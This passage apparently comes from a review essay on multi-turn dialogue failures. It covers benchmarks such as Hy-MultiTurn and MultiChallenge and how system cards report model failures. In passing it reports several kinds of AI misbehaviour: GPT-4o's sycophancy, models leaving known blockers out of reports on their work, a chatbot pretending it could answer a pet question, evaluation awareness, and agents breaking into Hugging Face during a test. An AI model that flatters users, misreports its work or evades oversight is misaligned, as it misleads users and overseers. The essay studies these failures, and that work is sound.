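| Object localization | Pick out the items that meet a complicated condition | The user wants care notes for some of ten office plants, depending on their type, location and symptoms. |
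| Action suppression | Hold back until the conditions for acting are met | A manager wants a quarantine plan for drug batches, but none of the agreed triggers has occurred. |
| Reference resolution | Work out what a vague word refers to | "Does it still go that way?" refers to a rule from a dozen messages ago, not to the ticket just discussed. |

Ye and colleagues then wrote 209 new tasks, about 35 for each mechanism. In real transcripts, several things often go wrong at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused a bad reply. Each task has 12 to 76 exchanges, which they call "turns".

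For each task, they fixed the correct answer and the scoring, then lengthened the conversation with unrelated small talk that could not change the answer. In one task the answer depends on the user being in seventh grade, so they rejected any added message that implied the user was an adult.

The test has 6,317 yes-or-no scoring items. A program checks the precise execution tasks. For the other tasks, GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro each judge every item, and the test averages their scores. The three models had a kappa of 0.835, well above the 0.41 to 0.65 that pairs of people reached on the ABC-Eval labels. Agreement was probably higher because an item such as "the list contains no lilies" leaves little to interpret. But a high kappa doesn't show that the judgments are correct, because the models can make the same mistakes.

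### The cat and the lilies

In one constraint memory task, the user remarks in the second exchange that there is cat hair all over the couch. The cat never comes up again, and more than forty exchanges about skincare, television and yoga follow. In exchange 45, the user asks for ten pretty, long-blooming flowers for the living room and bedroom, and suggests lilies, which can kill cats, and roses.

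The task has a gate, which is an item that the reply must pass to get any credit at all. Here, the list must not contain any flower that is poisonous to cats, including tulips and hyacinths. Other items reward the reply for warning the user and suggesting safe alternatives. Each item has a weight, and a reply that passes the gate gets

partial credit = total weight of the items it satisfies / total weight of all items.

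A reply is fully correct only if it satisfies every item. Suppose that, besides the gate, the items are a warning about lilies (weight 4), exactly ten flowers (weight 3) and only long-blooming flowers (weight 3). With these invented weights, four possible replies would score as follows:

| Reply | Partial credit | Fully correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten long-blooming flowers, including lilies | 0% | No |
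| A warning about lilies, then a list that includes tulips | 0% | No |
| Ten safe, long-blooming flowers and no warning | 60% | No |
| The same ten flowers with a warning | 100% | Yes |

The reply with the tulips shows that remembering the cat isn't enough. Grok 4.5 made this kind of mistake in a pet-safety task, where it remembered the cat and recognized that lilies were poisonous but recommended other flowers that were also poisonous to cats. The "constraint memory" score therefore partly measures knowledge and care, so improving only the model's memory might not fix the problem behind a low score.

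### Partly right and fully right

Ye and colleagues tested 22 model configurations three times each. GPT-5.5 came first, with an average partial credit of 77.2%, but only 41.1% of its replies were fully correct. Its other replies therefore averaged about 61% partial credit ((77.2 − 41.1)/58.9). Many of these were mostly right, but a user would have had to find and correct their errors before using them.

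The share of fully correct replies also depends on how many items a task has. If a model gets each item right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will be fully correct on 81% of tasks with four items and 29% of tasks with 24. On a task with 176 items, the most in Hy-MultiTurn, it will almost never be fully correct. Ye and colleagues rank the models by partial credit for this reason. The stricter figure is still useful for price lists, legal notices and other documents that one wrong entry can make unusable.

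### Equal totals and opposite weaknesses

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are almost tied overall, but the scores for each mechanism show that they fail in different ways:

| Partial credit | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 77.2% | 71.7% | 71.6% |
| Constraint memory | 71.2% | 68.0% | 59.1% |
| Precise execution | 86.2% | 84.4% | 80.1% |
| Constraint synthesis | 84.9% | 53.8% | 83.4% |
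| Object localization | 90.7% | 87.7% | 92.0% |
| Action suppression | 60.9% | 59.9% | 64.8% |
| Reference resolution | 69.0% | 76.6% | 49.9% |

Gemini is about 30 points behind Claude at combining revised facts, and about 27 points ahead at working out distant references. Each score comes from only 35 tasks, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. A company that wants an assistant to maintain a frequently changing price list would have good reason to prefer Claude, even though the overall scores give no reason to prefer either model.

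In the pricing task, the annual price is the monthly price × 12 × a discount factor. If the final monthly price is 99 and the final discount factor is 0.85, the right answer is 99 × 12 × 0.85, or 1,009.80. A model that still uses the earlier monthly price of 129 would answer 1,315.80. Gemini made this type of error, reporting a price the user had since changed.

Another experiment suggests why. Ye and colleagues removed the models' earlier replies from the conversation and left only the user's messages. Gemini's score for constraint synthesis rose from 50.1% to 73.9%, while Claude's hardly changed (87.8% and 87.3%). Gemini had apparently been treating outdated values in its earlier replies as current. The experiment used one run and one judge, but the average across 17 models also rose, from 61.3% to 75.1%.

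The same change did not help with constraint memory, where the average fell slightly from 44.3% to 41.2%. The average rose to 53.4% when the models received a conversation containing GPT-5.5's replies. A good reply may turn a passing remark about a cat into an explicit condition, such as choosing plants that are safe for pets, and the model can then find that condition more easily later. Deleting old replies from the model's input might therefore make it miss more constraints, even though it would reduce another type of failure.

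Action suppression hardly responded to either change and had the narrowest range of scores, from 49.8% to 64.8%. In the drug quarantine task, there are signs of a problem, such as a temperature screenshot and an unsigned draft, but none is a formal trigger. The correct reply records these facts and says what is still missing. One subtle failure is to say that no quarantine is needed yet, then fill in the quarantine actions under "notes". Letting a model reason for longer raised overall scores by 7 to 14 points in the five model families tested both ways, but helped least with action suppression. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models tend to act and that more reasoning doesn't correct this.

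### How much the six mechanisms cover

To check how many real problems the six mechanisms account for, Ye and colleagues sampled conversations they hadn't used to define the mechanisms. A language model labelled the most serious failure in each of 1,875 conversations and found a substantive problem in 1,354. Of these problems, 643 (47.5%) matched one of the six mechanisms. The other 711 were mostly invented claims, failed tools, missing or incomplete answers, gaps in expertise, and problems with safety or refusals.

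A model could therefore do well on Hy-MultiTurn and still often make things up. The 47.5% is only a rough estimate, because each conversation has a single label and any second failure goes uncounted. Since the sample came from conversations already filtered for likely problems, it doesn't show how often ordinary conversations fail.

The overall score weights all six mechanisms nearly equally, although in the audit precise execution was the most common and object localization the least common. A developer who cares about the average user's experience would need to weight the scores by how often each failure occurs.

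Hy-MultiTurn is also only in Chinese, where speakers omit subjects more often than in English, so its scores for reference resolution may not carry over. Ye and colleagues chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly because they were hard and separated the models well, so the scores can't be read as failure rates in everyday use. The judges differed in strictness, by 9.6 points on average for action suppression, though they ranked the models almost identically.

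Tencent included its own model, Hy3, in the tests. Hy3 came eighth with 67.2%, and Ye and colleagues emphasise that it costs about one-fiftieth as much as GPT-5.5. They hid the models' names while choosing tasks, which reduces the risk of favouritism, but an outside group wouldn't have the same interest in the result. The tests ran from May to July 2026, before newer models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon came out.

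### When the request arrives in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tests models in a common situation, where users don't give all the details at once. It splits instructions from existing tests into pieces called shards. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs 5 hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will take Jay to be ready, and mentions the other facts later. A model that answers after learning the rate and the target, but before learning about the melting, will say 3 hours.

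GPT-4o-mini simulated a user who revealed at most one shard per message. Fifteen models received 600 instructions this way, for tasks such as programming, arithmetic and summarising. They also received each instruction in its original form and as a single message listing all the shards. Running each version ten times produced more than 200,000 conversations.

Scores were an average of 39% lower than with the original instructions when the shards arrived separately, but only about 5% lower when they arrived together in a list. Spreading the information over the conversation therefore caused most of the loss, and rewording it caused little. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two parts was enough to cause the problem.

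Laban and Hayashi also separated a model's ability from its reliability. They defined ability as the 90th percentile of its scores over repeated runs of the same instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Suppose two models both average 60. One scores 60 every time, so its ability is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The other has a 90th percentile of 95 and a 10th percentile of 25, so its ability is 95 and its unreliability is 70. Splitting the instructions lowered ability by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. The models could often still do the tasks, but their success varied much more between runs.

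Repeating the details helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it got the list alone, 59.1 when the shards came separately, and 76.6 when the user then repeated all the shards in a final message. That message contained everything in the list, so the remaining gap of about 14 points presumably came from the earlier conversation. Laban and Hayashi found that models often answered too soon and then relied too heavily on their own wrong answers, which fits the case of Gemini's outdated prices.

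The problem is smaller in newer models but persists. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, accuracy fell 33% when the test was repeated with newer models, though some lost only 10–20% on Python programming tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering. Most did worse when the question was spread over a conversation, but at least one kept nearly all of its accuracy.

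Scores also drop on real follow-up questions. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. This is weaker evidence that the conversation itself caused the drop, because patients' follow-up questions may be harder.

### MultiChallenge and the value of a specific question

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests models for four types of failure in 273 English conversations of up to ten turns. The model writes only the last reply. In one conversation, the user mentions while looking for a restaurant that his girlfriend has nut allergies. Later he asks for dessert recipes to make for her, without mentioning the allergies again.

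The two best models in the original test again had different strengths, shown here as the share of conversations that each passed:

| Type | What the model must avoid | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | Dropping a rule from the first message | 58.6% | 34.3% |
| Inference memory | Overlooking a relevant fact about the user | 37.3% | 41.5% |
| Versioned editing | Confusing different drafts of a document | 24.4% | 39.0% |
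| Self-coherence | Contradicting itself, often to agree with the user | 45.5% | 34.1% |
| Average | | 41.4% | 37.2% |

Self-coherence includes some cases of sycophancy, which none of Hy-MultiTurn's mechanisms targets. In one example, the assistant explains that an e-reader must be registered after it connects to wifi. The user later suggests that all that's left is to choose a book, and most of the tested models agree.

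Starting from a known failure also makes replies much easier to judge. For each conversation, a person wrote a yes-or-no question about the final reply, such as whether any of the desserts contains nuts. LLM judges given these questions agreed with human raters about 94% of the time. When the judges instead read the whole conversation and applied general criteria, agreement was about 37%. The human raters failed roughly three quarters of the replies, so a judge that failed every reply would have agreed with them roughly three quarters of the time. The judges without specific questions must therefore have accepted many bad replies.

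The early scores are low partly because Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept only conversations in which at least three of six chosen models failed. Scores have since risen a lot. Gupta and Siegel (2026), in *MultiChallenge Update*, revised 54 ambiguous tasks, changed the judge, and reported a best score of 65.7%, for Gemini 3 Pro. They wondered whether about 66% might be a ceiling for current methods. But by October 2026, Scale Labs, which runs the ranking, listed GPT-6.1 Sol at 82.0% and Gemini 4 Argon at 78.7%. Their margins of error overlap, so their order is uncertain.

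Progress was uneven across the four types. In Gupta and Siegel's results, the best score was 82.0% for inference memory but only 57.5% for versioned editing. The October list gives only totals, so it doesn't show whether versioned editing is still the hardest.

Total scores can also leave a strange result unexplained. In Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* ranking, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 56.0% without extended reasoning and 37.2% with the maximum amount. In Hy-MultiTurn, by contrast, every model family tested both ways did better with reasoning. Scores by failure type might have shown whether the extra reasoning led to one particular kind of mistake or whether something had gone wrong with the test.

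### Grouping tasks by which models fail them

Researchers can also let the types emerge from the results. Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, grouped test tasks mainly by which models failed them, on the assumption that tasks that defeat the same models probably have something in common. On 363 conversation tasks and five models, the method found six groups, which together contain 267 of the tasks:

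| Tasks in the group | Result |
|---|---|
| 162 | All five models failed every task. |
| 42 | All five models passed every task. |
| 21 | GPT-5.4 failed nearly all, and the others passed. |
| 21 | GPT-5.4 failed 77%, and the others failed all. |
| 11 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 70%, and the others failed 85–100%. |
| 10 | DeepSeek passed all, and the others failed most. |

When only one model fails a group of conversations, that model's developer has a short list to read. The largest group mixes ambiguous requests, formatting rules and accumulated constraints, mostly late in a conversation, so it isn't really a failure type. Pass-or-fail results can't separate these problems when every model fails all of them. The smallest group may be a coincidence, and Saban treats it only as a hypothesis.

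The method may be more useful for choosing a small set of tests. On single questions, Saban used 50 tasks spread across the groups to rank the weaknesses of a model that hadn't been used to define them. The estimated ranking had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.81 with the true one, compared with 0.34 for 50 random tasks. With 500 tasks, random selection did almost as well.

### The test user decides which failures appear

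Different users can expose different failures in the same chatbot. In *Revealing User Familiarity Bias in Task-Oriented Dialogue via Interactive Evaluation* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023), 20 employees of a technology company talked to a chatbot that finds and books hotels and restaurants. Half received scripted goals from MultiWOZ that the chatbot had been built to handle. The other half received open goals, which also included one or two realistic requests outside its abilities, such as finding a restaurant that allows dogs.

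Kim and colleagues labelled the errors in the resulting 99 conversations. The table shows the share of the chatbot's turns with each error:

| Error | Scripted goals | Open goals |
|---|---|---|
| Pretending to handle a request | 2.4% | 23.6% |
| Irrelevant reply | 14.6% | 23.4% |
| Repetition | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| Self-contradiction | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Poor fluency | 4.8% | 3.7% |

The chatbot pretended almost ten times as often with open goals as with scripted ones. When one user asked whether a restaurant was pet-friendly, it said yes and offered to book a table, although it had no information about pets. Rates of repetition, contradiction and poor fluency hardly changed. Pretending was one of the rarest problems with scripted goals but the most common with open goals, so a developer who tested only with scripted goals would have underestimated it.

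The study was small. Its open goals deliberately included requests the chatbot couldn't handle, so some increase was inevitable. The size of the increase among ordinary customers would depend on how often they make such requests. Participants complained about most of the other errors but not the pretending, because they had no way to check the answers. When Kim and colleagues tried GPT-4 Turbo on some of the failed exchanges, it avoided most of the other errors, but it too gave an unfounded answer about pets.

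The results of the newer tests also depend on how their users behave. In Hy-MultiTurn, the user sends the same messages whatever the model replies. Laban and Hayashi expect real conversations to go worse than their simulated ones, because their simulated user eventually supplies every necessary detail and never changes the goal. Neither test includes users who give up, or deliberately uncooperative users like those who provoked extra breakdowns in ChatChecker.

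## What do developers report about dialogue failures when they release a model?

When developers release a model, they report some dialogue failures, such as invented facts, ignored instructions and false claims to have finished a task. They do this mainly in the system card, which describes how they tested the model and covers dangerous capabilities and misuse at far greater length. Recent cards list named behaviours, and developers have often added to these lists after something went wrong. Many of the published rates come from deliberately difficult tests, so they don't show how often a failure occurs in ordinary use.

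### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that had passed its tests but flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI described the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May.

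The problem began in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model writes replies, receives scores for them from several reward signals, and becomes more likely to write replies like the high-scoring ones. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and had also made changes to memory and to how recent the data was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

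An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The main signal scores a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback has a weight of 30%, the frank reply gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71 and the flattering one gets 0.62. If the weight rises to 50%, they get 0.65 and 0.70, so training now favours flattery even though both signals' scores are the same as before.

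OpenAI then put the model through its usual checks:

| Check | What it involves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Prepared tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Tests mainly of harm by malicious users, and of high-stakes topics such as suicide | No specific test for sycophancy |
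| A/B test | A small group of users gets the new model, and OpenAI compares feedback, preferences and usage | The users seemed to like it |

The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the new reward encouraged favorable feedback of the same kind. A model that had learned to please users would therefore be expected to do well. Experiments on sycophancy have since found the same preference for agreeable replies.

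The expert testers came closest to identifying the sycophancy in GPT-4o. OpenAI staff had discussed it for some time, but it wasn't on the list of things to check in hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. If they had been asked to mark each reply that praised a bad idea, they might have produced a count rather than a general sense that something was wrong. OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' unease against good metrics, and it launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

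The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in a shorter statement that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

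### What OpenAI promised and what it did

The account of 2 May ends with six commitments:

- OpenAI would treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release.
- It would give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing.
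- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec, its published description of how they should behave.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process, and in the GPT-5 system card later that year it reported significant advances in minimising sycophancy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for mental health and for emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update, and said it reduced responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65–80%. The remaining failure rate depends on the earlier one. If the earlier version had fallen short in 10 of every 100 relevant conversations, the new one would do so in 2 to 3.5.

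There is good evidence that OpenAI now documents smaller releases. In autumn 2026 it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) for an update to two existing models, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra. Both have sections on hallucinations and deceptive interactions with users. OpenAI also keeps a public change log for the GPT-6 Astra card, where it disclosed correcting some health scores after finding a mistake in the test set-up.

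OpenAI has also reported unfavourable results. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays the main findings of the card for those two models. They performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. If a coding assistant describes its changes without mentioning that it couldn't run the tests, the user may reasonably assume that they passed. OpenAI released both models in November despite this decline.

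OpenAI also found in testing that the two models had become less resistant to attempts to get around their safety rules, so it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz thinks the problem is only partly fixed, but approves of OpenAI reporting it plainly.

OpenAI's tests found these weaknesses in the GPT-6.2 models, whereas the GPT-4o update in 2025 did well on its tests and worried only some of the people who tried it. The GPT-6.2 release therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would keep the harder part of its first commitment, which is to hold back a model with good scores if people who have tried it are uneasy about it.

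### How earlier chatbot releases reported failures

Before system cards, developers described their chatbots in research papers. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Google introduced Meena and evaluated it with the sensibleness and specificity average. Crowdworkers judged whether each reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. The score is the mean of the percentage of sensible replies and the percentage of specific ones. Meena scored 79%, and people scored 86%. The crowdworkers marked illogical, irrelevant and factually wrong replies alike as not making sense, so the score couldn't show which of these problems Meena had.

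*Recipes for Building an Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Facebook's paper on BlenderBot, includes human preference tests but also discusses failure cases, with sample conversations. The bot overused certain phrases, repeated itself, contradicted or forgot what had been said, and made up facts. It could also take in only a short stretch of the conversation and showed little deeper understanding of its subjects. Users would recognise these problems, and developers could work on them one at a time.

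### What recent system cards contain

System cards are much longer and cover many more risks. The table compares two cards from September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the most capable model OpenAI had widely released at the time. Each cell gives examples, and the examples in a column come from different tests.

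| | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue failures named | Ignoring explicit constraints, hallucinating inputs, falsely claiming to have completed a task, factual hallucinations | Deception about coding work, deception when a search tool is broken, hallucinations, emotional reliance among users under 18 |
| Definitions | Short descriptions, such as asserting claims that the model knows to be false | Some explicit definitions, such as "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored |
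| Rates with a denominator | Working around safety controls, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions | Resisting malicious instructions hidden in outside material, in 99.79% of test queries |
| Multi-turn tests | Harmful requests spread over several turns | Attempts to break the safety rules over several turns, and mental health conversations with simulated users |
| Severity | One incident outside the model's test environment, rated low | Separate count of flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour |
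| Comparison with earlier models | Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |

Both developers can define a behaviour, count it, grade it and compare it with an earlier model. But the most precise entries in the table concern safety controls and attacks. For more ordinary failures, Anthropic reports in its summary that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints, hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have finished, but gives no numbers. A developer choosing an assistant for long planning conversations would want to know whether a failure rate of 10% fell to 9% or to 1%.

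The multi-turn tests also mostly concern safety. OpenAI tested the model on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger, so the model has to combine signs from several messages. This requires attention to context, as the peanut and wheelchair examples do, but the stakes and the correct response are different. A model might learn to notice signs of suicidal intent across ten messages and still recommend a restaurant with stairs after the user has mentioned a wheelchair.

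Other developers organise their documents in a similar way. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) divides its risk assessment mainly into misuse and loss of control. The parts closest to dialogue failure are one on harmful manipulation and one on specification gaming (following the letter of a task while defeating its purpose), cheating and overreach. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index also lists a separate model card for Gemini 4 Argon. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) groups its safety tests under abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities.

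### Lists of behaviours and failure taxonomies

These cards support a limited version of the claim that releases rarely contain a failure taxonomy. Developers do name dialogue failures, but many of the names are also the names of tests. For example, a developer tests for deception with a broken search tool by making the tool fail and checking whether the model pretends it worked. The result shows how often the model fails in that situation. A taxonomy also has to help an annotator decide what, if anything, went wrong in an ordinary conversation.

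In the Edinburgh conversation, the restaurant with stairs would fit "ignoring explicit constraints", but the wrong hotel sum might count as either sycophancy or a factual error. Without a rule for such cases, two annotators could count the failures in the same transcript differently. Higashinaka's taxonomy and ABC-Eval, which researchers designed for labelling any reply, had to address this problem.

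Developers also put similar failures under different headings in their cards. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, it put sycophancy under attitude biases related to misalignment, next to bias in favour of AI. OpenAI has separate sections for hallucinations, health and deceptive interactions with users. A false statement about a medicine could belong in any of the three, depending on whether the evaluator is most concerned with the error, the possible harm or the possible deception.

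Names can change too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card has a section on "coding deception", while the October update and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) have one on "blocker deception". "Blocker" presumably means an obstacle that prevents a model from finishing its work. To track deceptive reporting across these releases, a reader first has to find out how much the two tests overlap.

The closest thing to a list of failures written for users appears outside the system cards, in Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*. In this guide, developers start from the problem they observe, such as a turn that ends before the work is done or a coding agent that repeats existing code instead of merging it. Each entry leads to advice on writing better instructions. These are recognisable failure types, but the guide is meant to help people work around them, whereas a system card is supposed to help people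 judge the model.

### Why the published rates are hard to interpret

A published rate can describe ordinary use or a set of hard cases. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, based on the observed distribution of conversations with an earlier model. By that estimate, about one output in 2,100 would violate the policy. If violations occurred independently, about one in 215 ten-output conversations would contain at least one.

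OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use, many of which its existing models had handled badly. It warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. If a model failed 10% of these hard conversations, and conversations like them made up one in 1,000 of the total, those failures would affect only 0.01% of all conversations. A hard test is useful for finding differences between models because an easy one would need far more conversations to show any failures.

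The choice of test cases can also hide failures. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra for hallucinations on cases that users had flagged, which is a sensible way to find mistakes that annoyed people but will underrepresent mistakes they didn't notice, such as Potts and Sudhof's confidence traps.

OpenAI also simulates deployment to get closer to real use. It did this for GPT-5.6 to forecast changes in disallowed content. For GPT-6 Astra, it used more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and the model received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Simulation on this scale can reveal rare problems that a test with 200 conversations would miss. But these were coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would behave with a customer planning a holiday.

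A combined score may conceal a change in the number of errors. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net accuracy was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. Suppose that the net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. With invented figures for 100 questions, the scores could look like this:

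| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 60 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Bolder model | 68 | 18 | 14 | 50 |

The scores are equal, but a user of the bolder model would read almost twice as many false statements. In this case Anthropic described the change in its summary, so readers don't have to rely on the net score.

A related weakness of pass-or-fail rates is that they treat mild and serious failures alike. An assistant that opens with "Great question!" and one that endorses a plan to stop taking a prescribed medicine are both agreeable, but developers should not count them as the same failure. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) criticizes pass-or-fail measures of sycophancy for this reason. Keough scored 8,830 responses from eight variants of Gemini (generations 2.0 to 3.0) on five-point scales for sycophancy, truthfulness and how specific a refusal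 was.

In its card for Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026, Anthropic used a graded scale for evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge scored each test transcript from 1 to 10, using evidence from inside the model. A score of 6 or more meant awareness had affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

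This gives readers a definition, a scale, a threshold, a unit and earlier models for comparison, far more than they get for most dialogue failures. The forum post by cheema still criticises the card for confusing wording about how common the awareness was, and for giving little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour. The second criticism matters for every other rate in the card, because if a model contradicts itself less when it suspects a test, the test will understate how often it fails in ordinary use.

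OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol side by side, but it warns against comparing the results with scores in older cards because its policies, graders and datasets have since changed. It has also replaced or dropped some tests on which recent models scored close to the maximum. These decisions are reasonable, but they prevent readers from reliably tracking a failure over time by copying numbers from successive cards.

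### Why developers report failures this way

Developers prioritise safety risks over general behaviour. OpenAI said in May 2025 that its process for reviewing general behaviour had been less robust and formal than its process for the safety risks it already tracked. Tests for harm by malicious users could block a launch, while tests for hallucination and deception were mostly used to track progress.

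The cards' page counts reflect this priority. In Anthropic's September card, the sections on catastrophic risk and cybersecurity take up about 45 pages, compared with about two for "Misleading users" and about five for honesty and hallucinations. The GPT-6 Astra card has about one page on hallucinations and 28 on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. Page counts are a crude measure, and both cards also discuss deception elsewhere, but a developer that believes its model could help someone attack a power grid has good reason to write about that first.

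Regulation probably adds to the imbalance. Anthropic has a framework for assessing systemic risks, which it uses to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A developer that must document these risks will collect evidence about them for every major release, but it has more freedom to decide whether to count how often a model forgets constraints in a dialogue.

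Developers also tend to add to their lists of named behaviours after incidents. The GPT-4o update led OpenAI to add sycophancy tests. In the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, OpenAI reused the deceptive behaviours from the GPT-5 card and added two it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking for unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, the company tightened its controls on training and evaluation, and discussed in its next card how one of its tests related to the incident.

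When a developer builds its list of failures from past incidents, the failures are real and it can check whether it has fixed them. But the list depends on which incidents happened and which of them somebody noticed. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that it can't predict every problem and that its tests will sometimes lag behind what it learns from real use. This approach is especially likely to miss quiet failures, because a wrong sum that the user never discovers won't lead to an incident.

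Measuring ordinary failures well is also slow and expensive. OpenAI published safety results for at least five releases or updates between 3 September and 17 November 2026, and trained people would have to label thousands of conversations for each one. They would still disagree about many contradictions. OpenAI's 2025 commitments allow for this, since they cover behaviour the company can't yet measure perfectly.

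Disclosure also has drawbacks, although this explanation rests more on developers' incentives than on anything they have said. A company that publishes a contradiction rate of 3% may look worse than a competitor that publishes no rate, even if the competitor's model is less consistent. Details of successful attacks could also help people repeat them. That is a good reason to withhold the exact wording of a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety rules), but a much weaker reason to withhold how often a model forgets what users have told it, such as that they use a wheelchair.

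Developers still report some failures. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than the company's recent models, and more often followed instructions to assert something false when it judged the harm to be low. A company's own documents can also differ in emphasis, as they did for the 5.2 release. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), says that testers found the models communicated more clearly than their predecessors. The system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in a biology exercise, such as citing research with only shallow relevance and overestimating how new an idea was. Both descriptions can be true, since a clearly written answer can still cite the wrong study.

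## What should a failure report in a model release contain?

A failure report should show how often each type of dialogue failure occurs, how serious the failures are, how certain the figures are, and how they compare with the previous model's. It should also include examples and an estimate of how many real failures fit none of the types. To write one, a developer has to sample conversations, define failure types, label the conversations and measure how well the labellers agree. Current system cards contain some of this information, but rarely all of it for an ordinary failure such as a forgotten constraint. The best-tested precedent comes from machine translation.

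### The precedent in machine translation

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a scheme for classifying translation errors that came out of EU research projects in the 2010s. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted it to compare ten sets of translations from English into German and ten from Chinese into English. Most came from machines and a few from people. Professional translators highlighted each error and gave it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. Each error adds to a penalty:

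| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled for individual errors to be marked | 25 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Matter of taste | 0 |

A segment (usually a sentence) with one major mistranslation, two awkward phrases and a misplaced comma gets 5 for the mistranslation, 2 for the awkward phrases and 0.1 for the comma, for a total of 7.1.

The same translations already had ratings from WMT, an annual machine translation competition. For Chinese to English, crowd workers' ratings ranked a professional's translation last of nine. Ranking by error labels instead put it first and moved the system DiDi_NLP from second to eighth.

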